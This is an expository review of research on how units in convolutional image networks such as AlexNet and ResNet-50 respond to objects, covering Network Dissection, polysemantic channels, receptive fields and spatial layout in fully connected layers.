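Objects matter for recognising scenes. Zhou and colleagues started with photographs in which people had outlined every object. They deleted the objects one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the scene's score least, until the network no longer recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms and the paintings in 81% of the art galleries. A unit that responds to beds would therefore help this network recognise bedrooms.

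To look for such units, they showed paid workers the 60 images that activated each channel most, cropped to the region that caused the activation. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. Three of the images were decoys that the workers had to reject before they could submit their answers.

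In every layer, around 60% of the channels passed the threshold of 75% fitting images. In both networks, the early layers had more channels for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. Channels for object parts were most common around conv4 of the ImageNet network. The scene network had more channels for whole objects than the ImageNet network, although only the ImageNet network was trained on object labels.

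Zhou and colleagues counted 115 channels that did not detect objects among the 256 in the scene network's pool5 layer (the pooled output of conv5), which leaves 141 that did. They report that 15 of the ImageNet network's channels detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs, but they do not give the total number of object detectors in that network.

The figure of 141 is a high estimate. It seems to include channels for grass and roads, which the workers' instructions listed as regions and surfaces rather than as objects. It probably also includes channels below the 75% threshold, because only about 154 of the 256 channels would have passed, and some of those must have been for colours, textures or parts.

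Several channels often detected the same object. Six detected lamps, each a different type, and nine detected people at different sizes or doing different things. Many of these channels therefore responded to only some facets of an object. The number of channels for an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguishes scenes (0.84) than with how often it appears in photographs (0.54).

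Mixed units could be on either side of the 75% threshold. A channel whose top images were half lamps and half trees would score 50% and fail, but one with 50 lamps and 10 trees would pass as a lamp detector. A channel that responded to a single pattern that people find hard to name would also fail.

### Matching channels to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with an automatic comparison. They combined several image collections into one dataset with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a single pixel can count as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method works as follows for each channel:

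1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation map, a 13×13 grid for conv5.
2. Find the activation that only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation, and mark every pixel above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels in the whole dataset that are both marked and labelled with the concept. Divide this by the number that are marked, labelled or both. The result is called intersection over union (IoU).
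5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, call the channel a detector for that concept.

An IoU of 1 would mean that the marked pixels coincide exactly with the labelled ones, so the cut-off of 0.04 is low. The marked pixels cover 0.5% of all pixels. If cars cover 1%, the IoU reaches 0.04 once about 0.058% of all pixels are both marked and part of a car, which is less than 12% of the marked pixels. A channel at the cut-off responds to cars far more than chance would predict, but about 88% of its strongest responses could be to other things.

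A channel can also pass the cut-off for several concepts. Bau and colleagues note this, but keep only the highest-scoring concept. A channel that detected both cars and trees would appear in their results as a detector for only one of them.

In AlexNet, detectors for colours and textures dominated conv1 and conv2, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in conv5. This held whether the network was trained on ImageNet or on scenes, though the scene network again had more detectors for high-level concepts. ResNet's last convolutional layer had detectors for the most concepts, followed by those of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

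The list of concepts limits how accurate the automatic labels can be. For the channels of the scene network that people could interpret consistently, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in conv5, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In conv1, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. One channel in the ImageNet network got the automatic label "sky" where a person had written "blue". Another, in conv5, got "cat" where a person had written "animal faces", which made the channel look more specific than it was.

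### Rotating the axes

Even if a channel matches a concept, that might not mean the channel has a special role. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others reported that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret as single units. If so, a researcher could find a lamp detector by adding up channels at random.

Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of the scene network. At each position in the image, conv5's 256 channels give 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per channel. Rotating this space preserves the distances between points but replaces each axis with a weighted sum of the original axes.

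For example, suppose a layer has two channels. Channel a has an activation of 10 for lamps and 0 for trees, and channel b has 0 for lamps and 10 for trees. Rotating them by 45 degrees produces the new units (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first has an activation of 7.1 for both lamps and trees, so it is mixed. The second has −7.1 for lamps and 7.1 for trees. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and every image would be classified exactly as before.

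Randomly rotating all 256 axes reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The original channels are therefore much better aligned with human concepts than random combinations are, contrary to the 2013 claim.

The loss of detectors after rotation is good evidence that AlexNet's convolutional channels are not all thoroughly mixed, since each rotated unit is a mixture of all 256 channels. But it doesn't show how many of the original channels are unmixed. Even if every channel in a layer responded to two unrelated objects, a rotation that combined hundreds of objects in each unit could still remove most of the layer's detectors.

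The alignment also depends on how the network is trained. Three more networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors, but training without dropout produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, considerably reduced the number of detectors but left accuracy about the same. Bau and colleagues suspect that rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training.

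### An aeroplane unit in VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later applied the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that had learned to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They marked the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%, and used a separate network to label the pixels from a set of 1,825 concepts.

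| Layer | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-last convolutional layer | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Last convolutional layer | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

These are numbers of different concepts, not of channels, and several channels can match the same concept. The last layer has 512 channels. Whole objects become more common towards the end of the convolutional layers, while the number of parts peaks slightly earlier.

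Channel 150 in the last layer matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. The researchers then tested the channel as an aeroplane classifier on ImageNet, which has two classes of aeroplane, by checking whether its highest activation anywhere in a photograph exceeded a threshold. Its balanced accuracy was 85.6%, which is the average of the percentage of aeroplane photographs above the threshold and the percentage of other photographs below it.

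That is a good result for a single channel in a network whose training labels never named aeroplanes as objects. But if both percentages are about 85.6%, the channel's response also exceeds the threshold for around 14% of the photographs in the other 998 classes. Aeroplanes make up two of the 1,000 classes, so only one in 85 photographs that exceed the threshold would show one. A strong response is therefore weak evidence of an aeroplane, even though the channel responds to most aeroplanes.

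### The "bus" units

Gale and colleagues raised this objection in 2020 about channels that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors. They tested 49 of these channels, taken from a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and a GoogLeNet and a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They used 100,000 photographs, 100 from each ImageNet class, of which 300 came from the bus classes (school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses). The table shows six of the 49 channels.

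| Network and channel | IoU | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, others | Buses in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes, 20 | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| VGG-16, scenes, 191 | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
| VGG-16, scenes, 333 | 0.08 | 101.7 | 17.5 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes, 824 | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet, 494 | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet, 582 | 0.08 | 125.7 | 22.0 | 58 |

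All 49 channels were more active for buses on average, but none had more than 58 buses among its top 100 photographs. A random 100 photographs would usually contain no buses, so 58 still indicates a very strong preference. In VGG-16, channels with a higher IoU tended to have more buses in their top 100. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, however, the channel with the highest IoU had no buses in its top 100.

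A channel can locate buses fairly well without a single bus in its top 100, as an invented dataset shows. The dataset has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, and ten of the images show a bus that covers 4,000 pixels. The channel marks 3,000 pixels of each bus. It also marks 100 pixels in each of 200 other images, perhaps a row of windows on a building. The marked pixels make up 0.5% of the dataset, as the method requires.

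The intersection is 30,000 pixels and the union is 60,000, so the IoU is 0.5, far higher than for any of the real bus channels. But only ten of the 210 images with marked pixels (5%) show a bus. The small marked areas in the other 200 images hardly affect the IoU because it counts pixels, whereas a classification test counts each photograph once. If the windows also produce slightly higher peaks than the buses do, none of the 100 photographs with the highest peaks will show a bus.

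A channel can also classify well without locating the object. If it responded to the road under every bus and to no other road, it would perfectly identify the photographs with buses, but the pixels it marked would not overlap with the buses.

The two tests also used different images. An ImageNet street scene labeled "traffic light" might also contain a bus, but it would still count as an error for the channel. This could explain some of the apparent errors, but it probably doesn't explain a top 100 without a single bus.

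The objection is a good one when the question is whether a unit responds to only one object. Overlap with buses shows that the channel responds to buses, or to something on them, but it does not rule out responses to other objects. But Gale and colleagues do not say what the other photographs show. If most of them were of trucks and trams, the channel would respond to large vehicles and would not be mixed.

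### Convolutional channels that respond to unrelated things

Several convolutional channels respond to things that seem unrelated. In an early example, Yosinski and colleagues saw a conv5 channel respond to both dog faces and flowers. They add that the channel's synthetic pictures partly show the flowers but its top nine photographs don't, so the synthetic pictures indicated the mixture better in this case.

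*Network Dissection* also contains examples of units that respond to more than one kind of thing, although its automatic labels don't show this. One GoogLeNet channel responds to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues call these "concept generalizations". The term seems fair for horses and dogs, which could both be examples of "four-legged animal", and a jet's body is roughly a white ellipsoid.

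Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that these have no subtle feature in common, because the synthetic pictures show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A cat's eyes might resemble headlights, much as a turtle's outline might resemble goggles, but it is hard to think of a shape that furry legs share with the front of a car. Shape or category is therefore a less plausible explanation for this unit than for AlexNet's unit 22, which makes it a more convincing example of a mixed unit.

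Olah and colleagues do not think most units are like this. In the same network, they describe a unit that responds to dog heads in any pose, and a family of units that respond to curves. Their evidence for the curve units goes beyond pictures. The units respond to artificially drawn curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit's response faded and the unit for the next orientation became active. They also built curve detectors by setting weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals. Even so, they write that the curve units might occasionally respond to something else.

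After studying units for thousands of hours, they conclude that the typical unit, or in some cases a combination of units, is understandable. They give no count of either kind.

### Measuring mixtures in later networks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine deeper networks. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a channel in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Their method uses the preceding layer to check whether two classes activate a channel for the same reason.

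They first look for channels that contribute to the scores of at least two classes. A channel qualifies for a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's contribution to the class score in more than 75% of the class's training photographs. Then they calculate how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the chosen channel, separately for each of the two classes. They compare the two resulting lists of numbers using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same inputs contribute in the same proportions and 0 if the lists have no inputs in common. They call the channel polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5.

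Two breeds of dog would probably activate a channel through the same inputs, such as those for fur and snouts. For clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47, only just below a cut-off that the researchers chose by hand, so the two responses must share quite a few inputs. Almost all the pairs of classes below the cut-off were also far apart in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, which supports the choice of cut-off.

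Hesse and colleagues then split each such channel into two copies and removed from each copy the inputs that mattered mainly for the other copy's class. Across all the split channels, the copies averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own classes, but −9% and −21% for the other class. Removing the inputs for cauliflowers was bound to weaken the response to cauliflowers, so the stronger evidence is that the response to clocks did not weaken too. It probably would have if one shared feature had caused both responses.

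This is better evidence of mixing than a blended picture, because it shows that separate inputs produce the two responses. But the method finds only channels that are important for two whole classes, so it would miss a weak second response or a mixture of two textures. Hesse and colleagues do not report how many of the layer's 2,048 channels qualified.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored every channel in the last two blocks of ResNet-50 for polysemanticity. For each channel, they grouped the 50 image patches that activated it most into two to five clusters, then multiplied three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they follow class labels, and how clearly a model trained on images and text can name each one. Channels in the last block scored much higher, and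 the median channel there scored above three quarters of the channels in the block before it.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that mixing increases with depth, but their index is a weak basis for this. Two clusters of different dog breeds could score well, although they are facets of one concept. A channel that responds to two unrelated textures would score badly because textures don't follow class labels, and many channels in the earlier block respond to textures.

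The separation score has a more basic problem. To estimate how separated the clusters would look by chance, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the patches' positions together. This leaves the distances between the patches unchanged, so the comparison can't show how patches without clusters would score. The channel rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original.

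*CoE* (2025) reports a different pattern. It measures how widely a channel's response is spread over distinct meanings and finds a noticeable spread for most channels. Channels for elementary features and abstract concepts were clearer, and the more ambiguous ones were in the intermediate layers. But one example channel responds mainly to blue and less to yellow, which few people would call a mixture of unrelated objects.

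The number of images also affects which concepts such methods can find. *DUNE* (2026) separates the concepts that activate a unit, starting from the unit's strongest activations, and notes that including more activations may reveal a wider variety of concepts.

The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that single units "often" respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, and Nguyen and colleagues also used "often" for the blends in 2016. Neither the studies of ResNet-50 nor the earlier work gives a reliable percentage of mixed channels for each layer.

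### What is left of the contrast between layer types

Convolutional layers contain both object detectors and mixed units. Some channels respond mainly to one object or part, and others respond to several unrelated things. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 have mixed channels but no hidden fully connected layers, so mixing doesn't require those layers.

The two layer types could still differ in how common mixed units are. The studies that counted object detectors don't show whether they do, because those studies stopped at the last convolutional layer. Network Dissection requires an activation map, which fc6 units don't have. Zhou and colleagues could have shown workers the top photographs for fc6 units, but they labelled channels only up to pool5. Gale and colleagues tested both conv5 and fc6 in their rating experiment, and people recognised objects in about a fifth of the panels for each layer.

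The layers after conv5 may affect what its channels respond to. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's hidden fully connected layers, increased the number of conv5 channels from 256 to 768, and connected the average activation of each channel directly to the class scores. The network recognised scenes almost as accurately as before, and conv5 had many more detectors, which covered more concepts. Since they changed the number of channels and the later layers together, we can't tell which change was responsible. Increasing the number of channels further, to 1,024 or 2,048, added few new concepts.

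## Do receptive fields and spatial layout explain the difference?

In AlexNet, a conv1 unit takes its input from 11×11 pixels, while a fully connected unit can take input from the whole image. The pictures for convolutional units may therefore show one object only because there is no room for a second. The arrangement of a unit's inputs could also matter, since an fc6 unit has separate weights for different parts of the image and could respond to a turtle in one place and a diver in another.

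### How much of the image can reach a unit

A unit's theoretical receptive field is the square of pixels that can influence it. Its width r depends on the width for the layer below, r_prev:

r = r_prev + (k − 1) · j

Here k is the kernel width, the number of positions from which the unit takes input along each axis, and j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. For example, a pool1 unit takes input from three conv1 positions along each axis, spaced four pixels apart. The first position covers 11 pixels and each of the other two adds four, for a total of 19 pixels. Each pooling layer doubles the spacing for the layers above it.

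| Layer | Kernel width k | Input spacing j | Theoretical field | Measured field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | |
| pool1 | 3 | 4 | 19 | 17.9 |
| conv2 | 5 | 8 | 51 | |
| pool2 | 3 | 8 | 67 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 3 | 16 | 99 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 3 | 16 | 131 | 60.4 |
| conv5 | 3 | 16 | 163 | |
| pool5 | 3 | 16 | 195 | 70.3 |
| fc6 | 6 | 32 | 355 | |

(Spacings and fields are in pixels. The measured fields come from an experiment described below.)

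The fc6 row treats the layer as having a kernel six positions wide, because each unit takes in the whole 6×6 grid from pool5. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, give an equivalent rule for combining layers and also arrive at 355 pixels. The image is 227 pixels wide, so the field extends 64 pixels past each edge, where the network fills in zeros. Layers fc7 and fc8 have the same field as fc6.

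A conv5 unit's theoretical receptive field covers about half the image's area, which is large enough to include two objects, such as a turtle and a diver. Its theoretical size alone therefore doesn't explain why pictures for conv5 units tend to show one object.

### The part of the field that matters

Zhou and colleagues measured the smaller region that noticeably affects a unit, its empirical receptive field. From a set of 200,000 photographs, they took the ones that activated a channel most. They covered an 11×11-pixel square of each photograph with a random patch, ran it through the network again and recorded how much the activation changed. They repeated this with the square at every third pixel in each direction, about 5,000 runs per photograph, to map where covering the photograph changed the activation. They then shifted the maps so that the channel's most active position was in the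 middle of each, and averaged them.

At pool1, the measured fields are almost as wide as the theoretical ones. At pool5, they are just over a third as wide, averaging 70.3 pixels in the ImageNet network and 72.0 in the scene network. A field of that size spans less than a third of the image's width and covers about a tenth of its area. The method may underestimate the field of a channel that responds to a large area of texture, since covering one small square of the texture would barely change the channel's response.

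These fields are small partly because of geometry. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a pixel in the centre of the field can influence the unit along many paths through the network, while a pixel at the edge has very few. If a one-dimensional network has three layers, each with a kernel three positions wide and all weights equal to 1, a unit in the last layer depends on seven pixels, which have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to it. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has one.

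With more layers, this profile approaches a bell curve. For n layers with kernels of width k, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With k = 3, five layers have a theoretical field of 11 pixels and a standard deviation of 1.8. Twenty layers have a theoretical field of 41 pixels and a standard deviation of 3.7. Quadrupling the number of layers makes the theoretical field almost four times as wide, but it only doubles the width of the region with most of the influence. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) derives the same square-root growth by comparing each layer to a step of diffusion, in which a pixel's influence spreads to its neighbours.

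The formula assumes equal weights and no skipped positions, but random weights give a similar profile. Training can widen the effective field. Luo and colleagues found that it grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150 in a network that labels street scenes, still far below the theoretical field of 505 pixels.

If the same calculation included AlexNet's spacings, and assumed equal weights and average pooling instead of max pooling, the standard deviation at pool5 would be about 30 pixels. Roughly two thirds of the influence in each direction would then come from a strip 60 pixels wide. This is close to the measured 70 pixels, although the two figures use different cut-offs. AlexNet's small fields may therefore result more from its architecture than from training.

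Under the same assumptions, a pixel 60 pixels to the side of the centre would have less than a tenth of the central pixel's influence on a conv5 unit. Gradient ascent would therefore change mainly the middle of the picture, and a second object near the edge would add little to the activation. This is another likely reason why the objects in the conv5 pictures are centred, besides the averaged patches from which the ascent starts.

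A unit with a small field can still respond to different objects in different photographs. A dog's face and a flower can each fit into 70 pixels, and one conv5 channel responds to both. A small field may even encourage such responses. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) describes a conv5 channel that responds to the pointed tops of things, especially wolf ears and steeples. This channel therefore responds to images labeled as animals and images labeled as buildings. A larger field would also cover the wolf's face or the church roof, which would make the two easier to tell apart.

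A large receptive field doesn't make a unit respond to several objects either. Units in fc8 have the same 355-pixel field as those in fc6 and fc7, yet each fc8 unit's pictures mostly show one class. Field size can limit how many objects fit into a picture, but it can't explain why fc6 and fc7 differ from fc8.

### Different objects in different places

Where a unit's inputs come from may also explain the difference. This is an argument from AlexNet's architecture, not a published finding.

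An fc6 unit has separate weights for 36 positions spaced 32 pixels apart, so the first and last columns of the grid are 160 pixels apart. With empirical receptive fields of about 70 pixels, the image regions these two columns respond to are about 90 pixels apart. The unit's weights could therefore favour turtles in the left column and divers in the right column without the two preferences interfering.

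A conv5 unit also has separate weights for its nine input positions, but the first and last positions in a row are only 32 pixels apart. Each position has an empirical field about 60 pixels wide, so even the fields of those two overlap by almost half. Weights that favoured a turtle at one position and a diver at another would make little difference, because much the same patch of the photograph influences all nine.

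An invented example shows how spatial layout could affect selectivity. Suppose pool5 has one channel that is 1 wherever there is a turtle and another that is 1 wherever there is a diver, and both are 0 everywhere else. The grid has only a left and a right half. Unit A in fc6 has a weight of 1 for turtles on the left and for divers on the right, and 0 for everything else. Unit A′ has the same weights but subtracts 1 from the sum before rectification. Unit B has a weight of 1 for both objects in both halves.

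| Image | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turtle on the right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diver on the left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diver on the right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turtle on the left, diver on the right | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Diver on the left, turtle on the right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For A and A′, activation maximization would produce a turtle on the left and a diver on the right, so layout can explain why one generated image contains two objects. It does not explain why a unit would respond to unrelated objects in separate photographs. A′ uses layout as much as A does but responds to neither object alone, while B uses no layout and responds to each object alone, wherever it is. A and B are mixed because they have positive weights for both objects and no threshold that requires the two together.

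Layout could still affect whether a mixture is visible in the pictures. Suppose a conv5 channel responds equally to turtles and divers, and its picture has room for only one whole object. If the turtle fills a fraction x of the space, the diver fills 1 − x. Half a turtle probably produces less than half the response of a whole one, so let the activation be x² + (1 − x)². This is 1 for a whole turtle or a whole diver, but only 0.5 for half of each, so the ascent would end with one object. An fc6 unit with the same preferences could have a whole turtle and a whole diver in different places and reach 2. The pictures would then show one object in conv5 and two in fc6, even if mixed units were equally common in both layers.

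That would fit the rating experiment by Gale and colleagues, in which people recognised objects about equally often in the panels for the two layers. It fits the best-known blends less well, because the turtle with goggles and the dog with the bathtub are merged, not side by side. Unit B is a better model for these. If a single shape can partly activate both the turtle channel and the diver channel, putting that shape anywhere in the image raises B's activation, while diver features on the left or turtle features on the right do not raise A's. Layout is therefore a plausible cause of the pictures with several separate objects that Nguyen and colleagues report for fully connected layers, but not of the blends.

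AlexNet also gains little in training from distinguishing left from right, because its training photographs included mirror images. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, suggests this as one reason why some AlexNet units have two preferred orientations for an object. If turtles are as common on the left of photographs as on the right, a unit like A misses half of them. Preferences for the top or bottom of the image would be more useful, since mirroring leaves the sky above the grass.

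### Does position change what a unit responds to?

Researchers can test the layout explanation by moving a set of objects across the image. If an fc6 unit favours different objects in different places, the object that activates it most should change. For a turtle, a diver, a bell and a truck, unit A's activations might be 1, 0, 0 and 0 when the objects are on the left, and 0, 1, 0 and 0 when they are on the right, which gives a correlation of −0.33 between the two lists. Unit B's might be 1, 1, 0 and 0 in both places, which gives a correlation of 1, although B responds to two objects, as A does.

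The closest thing to a direct test is a study by Pospisil and colleagues that compared AlexNet's units with neurons in V4, a region of the monkey's visual cortex. They used 51 simple white shapes on a black background, each at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images. They showed the shapes at different positions and scored each unit on how well its responses at one position matched those at another. A score of 1 means that the unit's preferences are the same at every position.

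One conv2 unit preferred different shapes at different positions. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its responses had almost no correlation with those to the same shapes in the centre. Preferences became steadily more stable in deeper layers, and only conv5 to fc8 had median scores close to or above those of the V4 neurons. In fc7, the average correlation hardly fell even when the shapes moved by more than their own width.

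This result counts against units like A being typical of the fully connected layers. The stability is especially informative because it depended on training. Units in the fully connected layers of an untrained AlexNet very rarely reached the median scores of the trained network. An untrained fc6 unit has 36 unrelated sets of random weights, one for each position, so its preferences vary from place to place. Training could have kept this variation and used it for different objects, but it mostly removed it.

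The shapes are a limited substitute for objects such as turtles and divers, though. Among the ten fc6 units and ten fc7 units whose shape preferences were most like those of V4 neurons, the best photograph activated a unit four to five times as strongly as the best shape. A unit's preferences among plain white outlines could be stable even if its preferences among photographed objects were not. Pospisil and colleagues also left out units that responded to very few of the shapes, and these might include some of the most selective units.

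In a preliminary analysis, units with similar weights at all positions tended to have more stable preferences, but the relationship was weaker in higher layers. Comparing the weights is a promising way to test the layout argument because it needs no images. Each fc6 unit's weights form 256 maps of 6×6 numbers, one for each pool5 channel. If the weights for dog-like channels were high at the top and those for bathtub-like channels were high at the bottom, the unit would be using layout.

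Tripp found similar stability with other images. He moved pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana across a grey background and recorded units in the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. Most units preferred objects near the centre, where ImageNet's objects usually are. He also showed the networks a set of shapes in the centre and shifted up, down, left and right. In each network's last two layers, fc7 and fc8, the units' preferences among the shapes were about as stable across these positions as those of an example neuron from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area. A substantial fraction of units also responded most strongly at the same position for all or all but one of the shapes. Unit A would fail this second test, because it prefers turtles on the left and divers on the right, and many of the units Tripp tested may fail it too. The comparison with the neuron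 also leaves out fc6, the layer that receives the grid.

### Two objects at once

Activation maximization adds a second object only if the object raises the unit's activation, so its results depend on how units respond to pairs. Tripp showed AlexNet and VGG-16 each of four images alone above the centre, each of four others alone below it, and all 16 pairs. In every layer he tested, the response to a pair was typically between the average and the sum of the responses to the images alone.

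Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, measured the same relationship with bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes. For each unit, they fitted a straight line that predicts the response to a pair from the sum of the responses to each object alone. A slope of 1 means the responses add up, and a slope of 0.5 means the unit averages them, as neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex roughly do. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) extends the test to three objects, for which averaging would give a slope of 0.33.

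The average slope for AlexNet's fc6 was 0.656. In the typical fc6 unit, a second object adds less to the response than it would produce alone. Units A and B would instead have a slope of 1, because they add their inputs. A′ also differs from the typical fc6 unit, because it gives 1 for its preferred pair and 0 for each object alone, so its response to the pair exceeds the sum of its responses to the two objects.

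Suppose a unit's response to one object is 1, its response to another is s, and the line passes through zero. The response to the pair is then 0.656(1 + s), which is greater than 1 only if s is above 0.52. So adding a second object would raise a typical fc6 unit's activation only if the unit responded to that object at least about half as strongly as to the first. If s were 0, the second object would lower the activation by about a third. A synthetic picture with two whole objects would therefore be some evidence that the unit responds to each of them. The estimate is rough, since it applies an average slope from four kinds of object to synthetic pictures, and some units must differ a lot from the average.

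The slopes vary between networks and layers, and layer type does not seem to determine them. ResNet-50's class units, which are fully connected, had an average slope of 0.576, compared with 0.529 for a pooling layer in GoogLeNet. But Mocz and colleagues warn that an average close to 0.5 can hide large differences between units, as it did in the GoogLeNet layer.

These experiments placed the two objects at different locations, as in the layout argument. But Tripp never swapped them, as the same four images were always above the centre. Swapping would distinguish A from B. If an fc6 unit's picture showed a dog above a bathtub, one could paste a photograph of a dog above one of a bathtub, record the activation, then swap the photographs and record the activation again. A's response would drop from 2 to 0, while B's would stay at 2. None of these studies did this for the units that Nguyen and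 colleagues had pictured.

### A fully connected layer as a convolution

Long and colleagues point out that a fully connected layer is a convolution whose kernel covers its entire input, so the contrast between convolutional and fully connected layers is less fundamental than it sounds. Layer fc6 is a convolution with a 6×6 kernel and 4,096 channels. For a 227×227 image, its input is a 6×6 grid, so the kernel fits in only one position and each channel has a single unit. Layers fc7 and fc8 are convolutions with 1×1 kernels.

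On a larger image, the same weights produce a grid of outputs. For a 500×500-pixel image, the rewritten AlexNet produces a 10×10 grid, and each fc6 unit becomes a channel of 100 units that share the same 9,216 weights. Long and colleagues trained such networks further and used them to label each pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to.

The rewriting would also give fc6 the activation maps that Network Dissection requires. The maps would be coarse, with one value every 32 pixels, and each value would depend on an area larger than the original image. Even so, researchers could count detectors in fc6 the same way as in conv5.

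So if fc6 units differ from conv5 units, the cause must be something more specific than full connection, such as the wider kernel, the larger number of channels, dropout, or the layer's position in the network. The layout argument relies on the wider kernel and therefore applies less well to fc7. An fc7 unit takes in 4,096 numbers that have no positions, so it can weight a turtle on the left differently from one on the right only if fc6 units have already separated them. In this respect, fc7 has less spatial layout than conv5. If layout were the main cause of the blends, we would expect them mostly in fc6, but Nguyen and colleagues report them in both fc6 and fc7.

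### Networks that average over positions

Some networks discard information about where in the image each channel was active after the last convolutional layer. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed replacing fully connected layers like AlexNet's with global average pooling, which removes this information by averaging each channel over all positions to give a single number. In AlexNet, this would reduce pool5's 9,216 numbers to 256. The aim was to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training photographs too closely and does worse on new ones. Averaging helps because it has no weights to learn.

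*Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) explains that after averaging, the next layer in effect applies the same weight to a channel at every position, whereas without averaging each position has its own weight. Global average pooling allows a unit like B but not one like A, because a turtle on the left and a turtle on the right produce the same average.

GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 both average over positions before computing class scores, so their mixed channels don't depend on a layer with separate weights for each part of the image. But the channels' theoretical receptive fields can be very large. Long and colleagues give 907 pixels for the output units of their version of GoogLeNet. AlexNet's conv5 channel for dog faces and flowers is a clearer example of a unit that is mixed without receiving input from the whole image, because its receptive field can't exceed 163 pixels.

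Neither network has an equivalent of fc6, so a closer comparison would keep AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 but insert global average pooling before them. Each fc6 unit would then have 256 weights and no information about position. If the units' pictures still showed blends, layout could not be the cause. Pictures of single objects would make layout a much more plausible cause, although the smaller number of weights could also matter.

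The published experiments with AlexNet changed more than this, since Bau and colleagues removed fc6 and fc7 and tripled the width of conv5. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, added a version that also tripled the width of conv2, conv3 and conv4. This version had many more detectors than the standard AlexNet in its earlier convolutional layers as well as in conv5. Since the averaging comes directly after conv5, the gain in the earlier layers suggests that width accounts for at least part of the increase.

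The ranking of whole architectures by their number of detected concepts also gives no sign that removing the fully connected layers explains why convolutional channels respond to recognisable objects. VGG, which has hidden fully connected layers like AlexNet's, ranked above GoogLeNet, which averages over positions. Zhou, Bau and their co-workers add that VGG also had the most distinct concepts relative to its number of channels. However, these networks differ in many other ways, and a count of detectors can't show how many of them are mixed.

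## Why would one unit respond to unrelated objects, and does the network use it?

Spatial layout could explain why one fc6 picture contains two separate objects, but not why a unit would respond to a turtle in one photograph and a truck in another. That may happen because the layer represents each object across many units, because it has too few units, or because the turtle and the truck share a feature that people overlook.

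### Each class spread over many units

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for grandmother cells in AlexNet's conv5. They cropped images from the PASCAL dataset to show objects from 20 classes, and took each channel's highest activation. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a channel that could identify them fairly well by itself.

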